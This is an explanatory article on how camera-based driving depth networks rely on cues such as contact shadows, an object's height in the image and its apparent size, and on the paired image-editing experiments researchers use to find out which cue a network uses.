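# How driving perception models rely on shadows and other non-object cues

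## How can a network judge distance from a single image?

Many driver-assistance and self-driving systems use cameras to find obstacles and estimate their distance. The software is usually a neural network, which learns from recorded drives rather than from rules that an engineer writes. It may learn to rely on cues other than the obstacle itself, such as the dark patch under a car, how high the car sits in the picture, or the markings on the road around it. These cues are reliable most of the time, but the network can make mistakes when one is missing or appears without an obstacle.

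Much of the evidence on this question comes from monocular depth estimation, the task of using a single camera image to predict the distance at every pixel. The output is a depth map, an image whose values are distances. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metric depth, which is in metres, from relative depth, which leaves the overall scale open, so that doubling every value gives an equally valid answer. A car needs metric depth to decide when to brake.

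A network judging distance from a single image has to assume that the scene is typical, with cars of about the usual size standing on a road at about the usual distance below the camera. It needs these assumptions because a camera records the direction from which light arrives, not how far the light has travelled. A model car at a tenth of the size and a tenth of the distance therefore produces the same picture as the real one. The lens adds a further ambiguity. Liu and colleagues show that two cameras with different fields of view, at different distances from the same room, can produce pictures that look alike. A second camera beside the first would resolve the ambiguity, because near objects shift more between the two views than far ones do, and trigonometry converts the shift into a distance.

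### Training from lasers and from stereo pairs

Programmers found such regularities hard to write down, so the field advanced quickly only once networks could learn them from data. Saxena and colleagues published an early learning method in 2006, and in 2014 Eigen and colleagues were the first to use a deep convolutional network for this task.

The most direct way to train one is with a laser scanner. The scanner sits on the same car as the camera and measures the distance to many points in the scene. The network predicts a depth map, and a loss function computes the average gap between the prediction and the measurements:

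L = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − yᵢ*|

Here yᵢ is the predicted distance at pixel i, yᵢ* is the measured distance, and n is the number of pixels that have a measurement. Training adjusts the network's weights over many images to reduce L. Liu and colleagues report that only about 5% of pixels have a laser measurement in KITTI, the driving dataset used in most of the older work, and that laser data tend to be noisy for distant and moving objects.

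Stereo training does without the laser. Godard, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2016), in *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency*, introduced the best-known version, a network called MonoDepth. It works with disparity, the sideways shift of a point between two side-by-side cameras:

1. The network receives the left image only, and predicts a disparity for every pixel of both the left and the right view.
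2. A sampling step shifts the pixels of each photograph by these disparities, and so rebuilds each view from the other.
3. The loss compares the rebuilt images with the real ones. If a disparity is wrong, pixels land in the wrong place and the images fail to match. Two further terms penalise disparities that jump where the image has no edge, and disagreement between the left and right disparity maps.
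4. After training, the right camera drops out. The network predicts disparity from one image, and a fixed formula converts it into distance: Z = bf/d, where b is the spacing between the cameras during training, f the focal length and d the disparity.

The formula also shows that the same disparity error causes a larger distance error for objects farther away. KITTI's cameras sit about 54 centimetres apart. With an illustrative focal length of 700 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by about 38 pixels between the two images, and one 50 metres away shifts by less than 8. If the predicted disparity is one pixel too small, the estimated distance is too large by under 30 centimetres for the nearer object and by more than 7 metres for the farther one.

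A later variant needs only video from one moving camera. Successive frames replace the stereo pair, and a second network estimates how the camera moved between them. In *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) describe how networks trained this way can learn to predict infinite depth for a car driving ahead at the camera's own speed, because the car hardly changes from frame to frame, just as an infinitely distant object would. To address this, they left out of the loss any pixels that stay the same between frames.

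Since then, researchers have moved towards depth foundation models, which are large networks that learn from many varied datasets and are meant to work on any image. One of them, Depth Anything, was trained on 1.5 million labelled and 62 million unlabelled images.

All these methods penalize wrong distance estimates, but none specifies how the network should arrive at the right ones. If the darkness under a car helps predict where the car is, training will strengthen the parts of the network that respond to that darkness.

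### The pictorial cues

People effortlessly judge depth in a flat photograph using features that psychologists call pictorial cues. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) and *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) each take a list of these cues from research on human vision and apply it to networks. The two lists are combined below.

| Cue | What it indicates | What a road scene offers |
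|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | Objects on the ground sit closer to the horizon the farther away they are | Nearly always there, if the road is flat and the camera fixed |
| Apparent size | Farther objects look smaller | Useful for cars and people, whose true size varies little |
| Occlusion | A nearer object hides part of a farther one | Common in traffic, but gives only the order |
| Linear perspective | Parallel lines converge with distance | Lane markings and kerbs, which describe the road more than the obstacle |
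| Texture gradient | Texture looks finer and denser farther away | Mostly lost at low image resolution |
| Light and shadow | Shading reveals relief, and a shadow ties an object to a surface | A dark patch under almost every car by day |
| Focus blur | Objects off the focal plane look blurred | Mostly lost at low image resolution |
| Aerial perspective | Objects kilometres away look pale and bluish | Beyond the range that matters for braking |

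Van Dijk and de Croon expected only the first two cues to be useful on KITTI. Simple geometry converts the first into a distance if the camera's height is known, and the second if the object's true size is known. They list shading on an object's surface as a cue but not the shadow on the ground beneath it, even though they also report that pasting a shadow under objects the network had missed made it detect them.

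An object's position in the image can mislead people as well as networks about its distance. The cue depends on the ground contact point, the place in the image where the object meets the road, and an observer has to assume that the object really touches the ground there. *J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"* describes how the psychologist James Gibson hung a rectangle above a table on a hidden support and let people look through a peephole. They saw a larger, more distant rectangle standing on the table, at the spot where the real one's lower edge lined up with the tabletop behind it. The illusion disappeared once observers could move their heads or use both eyes, neither of which is possible for a network with a single still image.

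Newer networks appear to pick up most of these cues. Danier and colleagues froze 20 large vision models and trained small add-on networks to solve one task per cue from the models' internal features. The light-and-shadow task was to tell whether a given shadow belongs to a given object. Models that did well on these tasks also tended to estimate depth well. Depth Anything V2 came first overall, though no model was consistently strong on all six cues. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examines DINO, a vision model that learns from images without depth labels, and finds three families of depth-related features: perspective lines, soft shadows and lighting gradients, and abrupt changes in texture. Both results show that the models contain information about shadows, but neither experiment tests whether removing the shadow of a car or other obstacle in the road would change a model's distance estimate.

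### KITTI and its regularities

The features that training images share affect what a network can learn, and KITTI's images share many. In *Vision meets Robotics*, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe six hours of traffic recorded in and around the German city of Karlsruhe, all from one Volkswagen station wagon with two pairs of stereo cameras and a laser scanner on the roof. The raw data they released were all recorded in daytime, on five days in September and October 2011. They left night, tunnels, fog and rain to future work.

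Every camera sat 1.65 metres above the road. On a flat road, each row of the image therefore corresponds to one distance, apart from small shifts when the car pitches on its suspension or the road slopes. Van Dijk and de Croon found that the horizon stayed within about 10 pixels of its usual place. The obstacles also vary little. The labels cover eight classes, including a catch-all for things like trailers and Segways, but cars and pedestrians are the most common. This is partly because the labelling concentrated on them, but a mattress or a fallen fridge would be rare in six hours of ordinary traffic anyway.

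A network fitted to one such setting can do badly in another. When trained and tested on KITTI, MonoDepth had an average error of 12% of the true distance. When Godard and colleagues trained the same network on Cityscapes instead, another set of street scenes, its error on KITTI rose to 70%. Some of that gap must come from the different cameras, because converting disparity to distance uses the spacing and focal length of the training rig. Training on both datasets brought the error down to about 10%.

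Another relevant regularity in KITTI is the shadow beneath a car, which gives the car a high-contrast lower edge "in nearly all cases", according to van Dijk and de Croon.

### Contact shadows and cast shadows

*Shadow-Based Vehicle Detection in Urban Traffic* (Ibarra-Arenado, Tjahjadi and colleagues, 2017) explains why this dark patch appears under a car. The gap between the car's underside and the road is small, so the car blocks all direct sunlight and most of the light from the sky, and only a little skylight gets in from the sides. This holds in sunshine, under cloud and in rain, and even when the car is driving through the shade of a building, because the road around it still receives more skylight than the road beneath it. The paper concludes that the patch is a reliable sign of a vehicle whenever there is daylight.

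Researchers on human vision use "cast shadow" for any shadow that one object drops on another surface. For driving, it helps to separate contact shadows from cast shadows. A contact shadow is the dark area directly under an object, present even in diffuse light. A cast shadow here means only the shadow that an object throws across the road or onto other surfaces under direct light.

A contact shadow stays beneath its object and marks where it touches the ground, while a cast shadow changes direction and length as the sun moves. In *Distance mis-estimations can be reduced with specific shadow locations*, Hornsey and Hibbard (2024) state that the tangent of the light's angle above the ground equals the object's height divided by the shadow's length. A car 1.5 metres tall casts a 1.5-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a 5.6-metre shadow when it is at 15 degrees, which is enough to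 reach well into the next lane. *Scaling depth from shadow offset* explains that a shadow's border is crisp when the light source is small or the surface is close to the object, and broad and faint when the light is diffuse or the surface is far away.

People use shadows mainly to judge where an object stands. In *The art of the float*, Cooper, Casati and colleagues (2023) showed seven adults about 400 pictures each of a wooden box and a floor, and asked whether the box was floating, tilted or flat on the ground. Participants almost never said the box was floating when it had a shadow. They said so more often when it had no shadow, especially when the floor had a cloudy texture that gave no hint of its orientation. *On the Ambient Optic Array* describes a related demonstration in which a box seems to hover if its shadow is separate from its base, but seems to rest on the ground if shadow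 and indirect light are both absent. In both cases, the box is still visible without a shadow.

### When a sound cue is also a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on ordinary test data but fails when an incidental pattern in that data no longer holds. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to chance when the shapes changed position, because it had learned to classify them by location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the training images, so nothing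 in the data favoured shape, the rule people had intended.

Many shortcuts come from natural relationships. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can do well at recognising cows by detecting grass, but this fails when a cow is on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues add that making a dataset much larger does not remove the opportunities for such shortcuts.

The contact shadow is a better cue for a car than grass is for a cow, because a car in daylight always darkens the road beneath it, while a cow can walk onto a beach. It is therefore reasonable, though not certain, to infer a vehicle from a very dark patch of the right shape. But the lack of a dark patch doesn't mean the road is clear. An obstacle's patch can be faint or missing at night, when there is no skylight to block, or when a load sits high enough to let more light in underneath. A box lying flush on the asphalt has no gap below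 it to be dark. If nearly every car in a dataset has a dark patch, a network that requires the shadow will score almost the same as one that treats it as one clue among several.

A model can miss a real obstacle or report a false one where there is no object. A depth map has no labels, so an obstacle shows up as a region nearer than the road or background behind it. If the model misses an obstacle, the map shows the road surface continuing through it, while a false obstacle shows up as a region that appears too close on an empty road. A car may fail to brake for a missed obstacle or brake unnecessarily for a false one.

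Both errors also occurred in older detectors that were deliberately designed to use shadows as a cue. According to Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues, a common method measured the brightness of the open road and marked anything more than three standard deviations darker than the average as a possible vehicle. Shadows from the side of the road and other dark things on the asphalt also met that threshold. The shadow under a car close ahead could have such a gradual edge that the software missed it and counted the dark area as free road.

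An engineer could predict when those detectors would fail by reading the threshold in the code. A depth network has no such threshold, and its failures are hard to predict from its benchmark score. A KITTI image has roughly 466,000 pixels, and an obstacle 40 pixels wide and 40 high covers about a third of one percent of them, so a network can miss the obstacle entirely and still have a good average score.

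## How do researchers find out which cue a network uses?

To find out whether a network uses the car or its shadow as a cue, researchers have to test it on images where the two don't appear together. The stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues requires the same kind of test. A good score on an ordinary test set doesn't show which cue the network uses, because cars nearly always appear with their shadows in those images, as they do in the training images.

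Researchers therefore break the pattern themselves, usually with a paired test. They run the network on an image, change one thing in the image, run the network again and compare the two outputs. For a depth network f, an image I and its edited version I′, the effect of the edit is

D = f(I′) − f(I)

averaged over the pixels of interest and then over many images. Most depth networks give the same output every time for the same input, so any difference must come from the edit. Van Dijk and de Croon took this approach from research on human perception. They treated the networks as black boxes and measured only how the depth map responded to changes in the picture.

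A pasted car has no true distance, so the experimenter also has to decide what to measure. Van Dijk and de Croon averaged the predicted depth over a flat area on the front or rear of the car, so that the car's apparent length would not affect the result. They compared this average with the network's estimate for the same car at its original size and position.

### An invented example

Suppose an experimenter has 200 photographs of empty road and makes four versions of each: one with a car and its shadow, one with only the car, one with only the shadow, and one with neither. The experimenter counts a detection when the depth map shows something clearly nearer than the road at the spot chosen for the car. The detection rates below are made up.

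| | Shadow present | Shadow absent |
|---|---|---|
| Car present | 96% | 60% |
| Car absent | 14% | 2% |

An ordinary daytime test set consists almost entirely of cars with shadows and open road without them. The network reports an obstacle in 96% of the first kind of image and 2% of the second, so it would look excellent on such a test. In the row for images with a car, the network misses 4% of cars that have a shadow and 40% of those that don't. In the row for images without a car, it reports a false obstacle in 14% of images with a shadow and 2% of images of bare road.

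The shadow raises detection by 36 percentage points when a car is there and by 12 when there is none. This 24-point difference is an interaction, meaning the shadow's effect depends on whether a car is present. The network mostly uses the shadow to support other evidence of a car, and only occasionally reports an obstacle from a shadow alone. Because percentages have little room to change near 0 and 100, the interaction is also worth checking in odds. It remains there, since the shadow multiplies the odds of detection by 16 with a car and by about 8 without one.

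Researchers need images with a shadow and no car to tell whether a network responds to the shadow alone or needs both the car and the shadow. In images with a car, detection could fall from 96% to 2% in either case when the shadow is removed. A network that responds to the shadow alone would brake for dark patches on an empty road, and one that needs both would not.

### What each kind of edit isolates

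**Pasting an object into an image** shows how a network responds to that object at a chosen place and size. Van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI images and noted where each had stood relative to the camera, for example one lane to the left and facing it. They also marked the free spots in their test images so that they pasted each car only where it would look plausible. This let them vary a car's position and size separately, whereas the two change together in real traffic. Researchers can also use pasting to test objects that are missing from the training data.

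**Deleting an object** shows whether its surroundings are enough to produce a detection, and deleting parts of it shows which parts matter. Van Dijk and de Croon erased pieces of a car until the network no longer detected it. Deleting a whole object is harder because software has to generate the background behind it. *OmniEraser* (2025) reports that such software commonly leaves shadows and reflections behind or fills the hole with something shaped like the missing object. Either fault can spoil a removal test. If a car's shadow remains, for example, the experimenter unknowingly tests the network on a shadow instead of an empty road.

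**Recolouring** separates hue from brightness and texture. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth's average error on KITTI was 12.4% on normal images, 13.0% on greyscale ones and 12.8% when they gave objects false colours but kept the brightness. The network therefore depended little on hue. The error rose to 24.4% when they painted every object in the average colour of its class. This removed texture and internal edges together, and probably the shadows on the road too, so the result doesn't show which of them the network needed.

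The most direct way to test whether a network uses shadows is to add or erase one. Researchers can also change the shadow's darkness, thickness or position in small steps. A response that grows steadily with darkness is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. Contact shadows and cast shadows need separate edits, because a network could depend on one and not the other.

Researchers can **re-render a simulated scene** with one physical factor changed, and the computer works out all the visible effects. They also know the true distances. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine depth models on 13,693 variations of 38 scenes containing chairs, desks, cabinets, fish or cacti. The paper distinguishes two kinds of robustness, stable accuracy and consistent predictions. If an object is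 10 metres away and a model's estimate changes from 9 metres to 11 when a lamp moves, the error is 10% both times, so the accuracy is stable but the predictions are inconsistent.

In these tests, lighting changes were among those that affected accuracy least. They averaged 0.18 on the paper's instability measure, where lower is better, against 0.55 for a combined change of zoom and camera position. But this is weak evidence about shadows on roads. The lighting edits changed the number, strength and type of lamps, so shadows changed along with other aspects of the lighting. Nugent and colleagues also rescaled each prediction to fit the object's true depths before measuring the error. This would hide the mistake that matters most for driving, which is placing the whole object at the wrong distance.

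### Confounds and controls

A pasted object has a hard outline, and its sharpness and lighting come from another photograph. A network might react to these instead of to the object. Van Dijk and de Croon checked for this with a control set in which a car's size and position changed together, as they would if it really drove away. Three of the four networks gave roughly the right relative distances, so pasting alone did not disrupt their estimates. The fourth overestimated the distance even in this set, which makes its other results harder to interpret. Researchers can also use a sham edit, in which they paste a piece of empty road onto empty road. If the network detects an obstacle there, it is reacting to the seam.

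Pasting an object into an image can also make a network miss it. In TU Delft's *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, de Croon says the network missed a large white fridge because the pasting had not created enough contrast between the fridge and the road. A real fridge might have had a darker lower edge, so the miss could be partly a product of the method.

A second problem is that a car without a shadow looks unnatural in daylight, so the network's output might change simply because the image is strange. People, too, more often judge a box to be floating when it has no shadow, and a floating car would be at a different distance from one on the road. To test whether strangeness explains the change, an experimenter can make equally odd edits that leave the shadow alone, such as adding a dark patch to the car's roof, or can replace the shadow with a pale patch of the same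 size. If only the loss of darkness under the car affects detection, strangeness is a poor explanation. The experimenter can also check the result on real photographs of cars with faint shadows, such as those taken at dusk.

An edit that moves the sun changes the colour and brightness of the whole scene as well as the shadows, so either may explain a change in the network's output. To separate the two, researchers can edit only the shadow's pixels, or apply the same relighting to the scene without the car and subtract the resulting change in output. The cleanest option is to use a renderer to stop one object from casting a shadow without changing the lights.

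*Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026), a study of indoor depth errors, shows how much difference a matched control can make. The researchers took regions where a depth model had failed, labelled each with a likely cause, such as poor lighting or lack of texture, and edited the image to remove that cause. They made the same edit to a control region of similar size, depth and starting error that lacked the supposed cause. If the label was right, the edit should have helped the labelled region more. Only one of the four tests supported its label, and the researchers call that test exploratory because they had changed the controls after an earlier null result.

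They also averaged their results within each scene before comparing, which accounts for having few backgrounds. Edits of one photograph share the same road, light and camera angle, so a hundred of them don't count as a hundred independent tests. In the invented example, the 60% detection rate for cars without shadows has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 200 backgrounds. The margin would be about 12 points with 60 backgrounds, the number van Dijk and de Croon used for their main shadow test, and more than 40 points with five. A picture of one missed fridge shows that a failure can happen, but it is almost no help in estimating how often.

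### Tools for editing shadows

A black strip painted under an object is enough for a crude test. Realistic edits are harder, because a shadow has to match the position of the sun, the shape of the object and the surface it falls on.

One early tool changes the position of the sun in images of road scenes. In *Shadow Transfer*, Carlson, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2019) trained a network to predict an image's brightness from a depth map, a map of object classes and a sun position, and then to add the colour. They tested it on simulated drives rendered under nine sun positions, which gave them a correct image to compare with each output. The similarity between the two ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. They had no correct images for the real images in KITTI, so they judged those results by eye.

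Shadow Transfer relights the whole scene, so it cannot isolate the shadow under one car. Testing MonoDepth on the KITTI images would also be circular, because Carlson and colleagues used MonoDepth's own depth predictions to help create them. *Winner of CVPR2026 NTIRE Challenge on Image Shadow Removal* (2026) describes a newer network that removes shadows using depth estimates from Depth Anything V2, so that network would likewise be a questionable choice for testing whether Depth Anything V2 depends on shadows.

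*UnShadowNet* (Dasgupta, Das and colleagues, 2023) addresses a more local task, erasing a marked shadow. One network brightens the shadowed region, another produces brightened examples that the first learns to match, and a third blends the result into the photograph. The method can learn without matching pairs of shadowed and shadow-free images, which are almost impossible to collect from a moving car. Although the work was motivated by driving, its reported gains over earlier methods come from three general shadow datasets, so it remains uncertain how realistic the results would be for the thin dark strip under a car.

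Some generative video editors are now designed to edit an object and its effects together. *ROSE* (2025) presents a model that removes objects along with their shadows and reflections, and *EffectErase* (2026) presents one that can also insert objects, including a traffic cone with a plausible shadow. Such editing is still unreliable. In *BeyondMasks* (2026), Ekin, Sanli and colleagues tested current removal tools on 180 pairs of videos and found that the tools often left shadows and other traces even when the area of the object itself looked right. Half of the pairs are real recordings from a tripod, one made with the object present and the other just after someone had taken it away. Similar pairs recorded on roads would make a good removal test that needs no generative editing.

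Reconstructed scenes offer more control, because the experimenter can remove or add cars in a three-dimensional model built from recorded drives. *R3D2* (Ljungbergh, Taveira and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 300 sequences from Waymo's driving data. Cars inserted directly had no proper shadows and looked out of place, so the team trained a generative model to add shadows and matching light. On crops around the cars, a standard measure of statistical difference from real images fell from 30.0 to 10.6, close to the 9.0 of the original reconstruction. Comparing a network's output on the images before and after this step would almost isolate the effect of shadows, but the step also changes the car's own appearance. The score also compares sets of images, so a low score does not guarantee that a depth network responds to an inserted car as it would to a real one.

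*GraftRay* (2026) uses a more physical method, tracing the paths of light between an inserted object and the reconstructed scene. It adds the object's shadow and reflected light while keeping the original look of the background, which is close to what an insertion test needs. *SceneForge* (2026) deletes an object from the three-dimensional model of an indoor scene and renders the scene again, so the object's shadow disappears too.

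### Attribution maps and probes

Two other methods look for cues without editing anything in the scene. An attribution map marks the pixels that influence a network's output. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, made such maps by training a second network G to hide as much of each image as possible while the depth network N still produced nearly the same depth map. G minimises

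difference(N(I), N(I × G(I))) + λ × (average value of G(I))

where G(I) is a mask with values between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), and a larger λ hides more. On KITTI, the masks kept a guard rail but dropped a white line on the road, and they always kept the area around the vanishing point.

These maps show where useful information lies, but not which property of it the network uses. If a map highlights the pixels under a car, the network could be using their darkness, their edge against the road or their height in the image. A hidden pixel may still be relevant. The mask is meant to keep a small set of pixels that is sufficient, so it may hide the white line only because the guard rail gives the same information.

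Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested attribution maps on models they had deliberately trained to use shortcuts, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of one age group. They confirmed each shortcut with an insertion test, adding the tag to other images and counting how often the model's answer switched to that group. The maps could reveal a visible signal if the user already suspected it. They worked poorly for a blurred background and for signals the user did not know about, and they sometimes highlighted a signal that the model did not depend on. Paired tests have part of this weakness too, because someone has to think of the cue before editing it.

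The small add-on networks that Danier and colleagues trained on the internal features of vision models are called probes. A successful probe shows that the features contain the information it was trained to find. The original model may never use that information, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, identifies as the main limitation of probing. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes deleting the information from the internal features and checking whether the model's output changes. In its experiments on language models, a high probe score did not mean that the model used the information.

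The gap between what a probe can read from a model's features and what the model answers can be very large. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked models that handle both images and text which of two objects was nearer, using rendered scenes where the objects' height in the image suggested the wrong answer. A probe on one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, found the right order in 99.0% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 42.8%. Strengthening the depth signal inside the model raised its accuracy to 71.4%. The same intervention raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%, even though probes could also read the depth order from its features almost perfectly.

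## Do networks go by an object's position in the image or by its size?

As a car drives away, it shrinks in the image and its wheels move up towards the horizon. Ordinary traffic images therefore cannot show which change a network uses to judge distance. The difference matters because size misleads when an object is unusually large or small, while position misleads when the camera tilts or sits at a different height.

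### Two formulas for distance

Both cues follow from the geometry of a pinhole camera. Light from the top and bottom of an object passes through the lens and lands on the sensor behind it, which creates two triangles of the same shape. The outer one has the object's height H and its distance Z as sides. The inner one has the object's height in the image, h, and the focal length, f, both in pixels. Since h/f = H/Z, the distance is

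Z = fH/h

For the second formula, the same triangles apply to the road. A camera at height Y above a flat road sees the ground contact point at a distance Z ahead and Y below the lens. It therefore appears fY/Z pixels below the horizon. If y is the row of the contact point and y_h the row of the horizon, counting downwards, then

Z = fY/(y − y_h)

This has the same form as the stereo formula Z = bf/d, with the camera's height above the road in place of the spacing between two cameras.

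The size formula requires the object's true height, so a network has to recognise what the object is. The position formula works without identifying the object, but it requires a flat road, a known camera height, a known horizon and a visible point where the object touches the ground. Both formulas require the focal length, which a network trained on one camera can account for without representing it separately.

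KITTI's rectified images have a focal length of about 721 pixels, and its cameras sit 1.65 metres above the road. In *GVDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the height from the laser data as 1.659 metres, which confirms that figure. Their estimates of the camera's pitch clustered around more than one value, which they attribute to inconsistent calibration between recordings.

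With these numbers, the contact point of an object 20 metres away lies 59.5 pixels below the horizon. Now suppose the car's nose dips by 0.8 degrees. The whole scene moves up by about 10 pixels, horizon included. A system that still assumes the old horizon measures 49.5 pixels and computes a distance of 24 metres. If the nose rises by the same amount, it computes 17.1 metres. The error grows quickly with distance:

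| True distance | Pixels below the horizon | Estimate if the scene moves up 10 pixels | Estimate if it moves down 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 119.0 | 10.9 m | 9.2 m |
| 20 m | 59.5 | 24.0 m | 17.1 m |
| 50 m | 23.8 | 86 m | 35 m |

Braking tips the nose down, so an uncorrected system would overestimate distances at just the wrong time.

Such a tilt hardly affects distance estimates based on size. A car 1.5 metres tall covers about 54 pixels at 20 metres whether or not the camera tilts. But if the car is really 1.8 metres tall and the system assumes 1.5, it computes 16.7 metres instead of 20, and its estimates will be a sixth too short at every distance.

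Engineers used these formulas long before networks learned anything similar. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* (2003), Stein, Mano and Shashua worked out how imaging geometry limits the accuracy of single-camera adaptive cruise control. In *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (2007), a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Stein, Ferencz and Avni name three main sources of error in the position formula: misplacing the vehicle's bottom edge, misplacing the horizon, and a road that isn't flat. They therefore rely on size to measure distance from frame to frame. A vehicle's physical width doesn't change, so the software smooths its estimate of that width over many frames and computes the distance from this estimate and the vehicle's width in the current image. The application also describes using lane markings and the car's own motion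 to correct the horizon, and the shadow on the road to help find the bottom edge.

No engineer makes this choice for a depth network, so researchers have to find out by experiment which cue it uses.

### Pasted cars at the wrong size or height

Van Dijk and de Croon made the two cues disagree. They pasted cars into KITTI images as if each had moved to between 1.0 and 3.0 times its original distance, in steps of 0.1. To move a car realistically from distance Z to Z′, they scaled it by Z/Z′ and placed its contact point at

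y′ = y_h + (y − y_h) × Z/Z′

In one set of images, both the object's position and its size changed. In another, only its position changed, and in a third, only its size. A network that used one cue alone would give very different answers for the last two sets. The table shows what each rule predicts for a car at three times its original distance, and what the networks did over the whole range.

| What changed | Position rule predicts | Size rule predicts | What the networks did |
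|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size | 3.0 | 3.0 | Three were close to correct; one gave distances that were too long |
| Position only | 3.0 | 1.0 | All followed the change roughly |
| Size only | 1.0 | 3.0 | None registered any change in distance |

The experiment dates from 2019, and the networks were small by current standards, but they were trained in several ways: MonoDepth on stereo pairs, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner on video, and Semodepth on both laser measurements and stereo. LKVOLearner was the one that overestimated distances even in the control set. With a sample of 1,862, the flat response to size is unlikely to be due to a few unusual images.

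A car shown at a third of its normal size on the same spot could be a large toy, and the networks' unchanged distance estimate would then be correct. A car that moves up towards the horizon without shrinking in the image would have to be a giant car far away. These images therefore show which assumption the networks follow when a car cannot both be of normal size and stand on the ground, rather than showing that the networks make a mistake.

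Size still mattered somewhat, however. When only position changed, MonoDepth's estimates varied more than in the control set. On average, Semodepth underestimated the distances, as it would if it still made some use of size, because the cars looked too big for their positions. The other three networks overestimated the distances, which is the opposite of what a size cue would cause, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

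People use both position and size to judge distance. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment by Sousa and colleagues in which the apparent size of cubes influenced people's distance judgements, even though the participants didn't know the cubes' true size and could also see where the cubes stood.

A network that goes by position doesn't have to recognize an object, so in principle it can judge the distance to a fallen load or an animal as well as to a car. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted invented shapes with unfamiliar textures into images, MonoDepth's estimates seemed to follow the shapes' lower edges. But the network first has to find the lower edge, and their shadow experiments suggest that it can get this wrong.

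### Tilting the camera

A network that uses an object's position also needs the position of the horizon. It could estimate this from each image, for example from the point where lane markings converge, or it could use a fixed position for every image. A fixed position works fairly well on KITTI, because the horizon barely moves between images.

Van Dijk and de Croon measured which of these MonoDepth does by reading the horizon off its depth maps. Combining the stereo formula with the position formula gives a disparity on a flat road of

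d = b(y − y_h)/Y

which is a straight line in y that reaches zero at the horizon. They fitted such a line to the road area of each predicted map, extended it to zero disparity, and compared the result with the horizon in the laser data. Across 1,892 unmodified images, the slope was 0.60 and the correlation 0.50. When the true horizon moved by 10 pixels, the one in the depth map moved by 6 on average, with a lot of scatter.

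Van Dijk and de Croon had expected the network to track the horizon fully or not at all, but the slope fell in between. Random errors in the laser-based horizon could explain this, since they would flatten the slope even if the network tracked the real horizon perfectly. To rule this out, van Dijk and de Croon ran a second test without the laser. They cut a smaller window out of each image at seven heights, from 30 pixels above the centre to 30 below, which imitates a pitch of two to three degrees. With the network's own horizon in the central crop as the reference, they report a slope of 0.71 for MonoDepth and a much tighter correlation of 0.92. The other three networks also underestimated the shift.

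The crops also changed the estimated distances of obstacles. Moving the crop window shifts an obstacle and the horizon by the same number of pixels, so y − y_h stays the same. A network that measured how far each obstacle is below the visible horizon would therefore give the same disparity in every crop. The disparities changed, which suggests that the networks depend at least partly on the obstacle's row in the image. If the slope of 0.71 for the road also held for obstacles, a 30-pixel shift would leave about 9 pixels uncorrected, nearly as much as in the worked example.

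People do something similar. In experiments with prism glasses by Ooi and colleagues, which van Dijk and de Croon cite, participants judged distance by an object's angle below eye level. They took eye level to be where they expected the horizon to be, rather than where they saw it.

Roll, a sideways tilt of the camera, causes a related problem. It raises one side of the image and lowers the other, so the contact row depends on how far left or right an object stands. With a roll of 2 degrees, an object 200 pixels from the centre moves up or down by about 7 pixels. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated roll by cropping windows tilted by up to 10 degrees in either direction. They then took a thin slice of each depth map, containing only road points at nearly the same distance. On a level road these points form a horizontal line, which tilts when the camera rolls. All four networks produced a tilted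 line, but it tilted less than the true one.

The networks therefore extracted some information about the camera's pose from the image, but they also relied heavily on the assumption that the pose was the usual one. That assumption was usually right on KITTI but is likely to be wrong on a steep ramp or in a van.

### Which cue carries over to other cars?

A network that has learned KITTI's camera will also be used with others, mounted at different heights. Koledić and colleagues estimated the camera heights in five driving datasets at between 1.46 metres (DDAD) and 2.15 metres (Waymo). A system that always used DDAD's height in the position formula would place everything in Waymo about a third too close.

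They also trained networks whose outputs build in one formula or the other. The first kind predicts depth as if every camera had the same focal length, and then multiplies the result by the real one, which is the correction that the size formula requires. The second kind predicts, for each pixel, the image row of the point on the ground directly beneath it. The position formula then converts that row into a distance using the actual camera's height and pitch. For comparison, a plain network predicted depth directly. This is how the networks trained on KITTI did, as average error in percent of the true distance:

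| Tested on | Camera height | Plain | Size formula | Position formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1.66 m | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| DrivingStereo | 1.74 m | 25.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Waymo | 2.15 m | 31.6 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| Argoverse | 1.68 m | 46.3 | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| DDAD | 1.46 m | 16.1 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

The three networks score nearly the same on KITTI itself, so someone choosing between them by benchmark score would have no reason to suspect that one would be off by almost half on another car.

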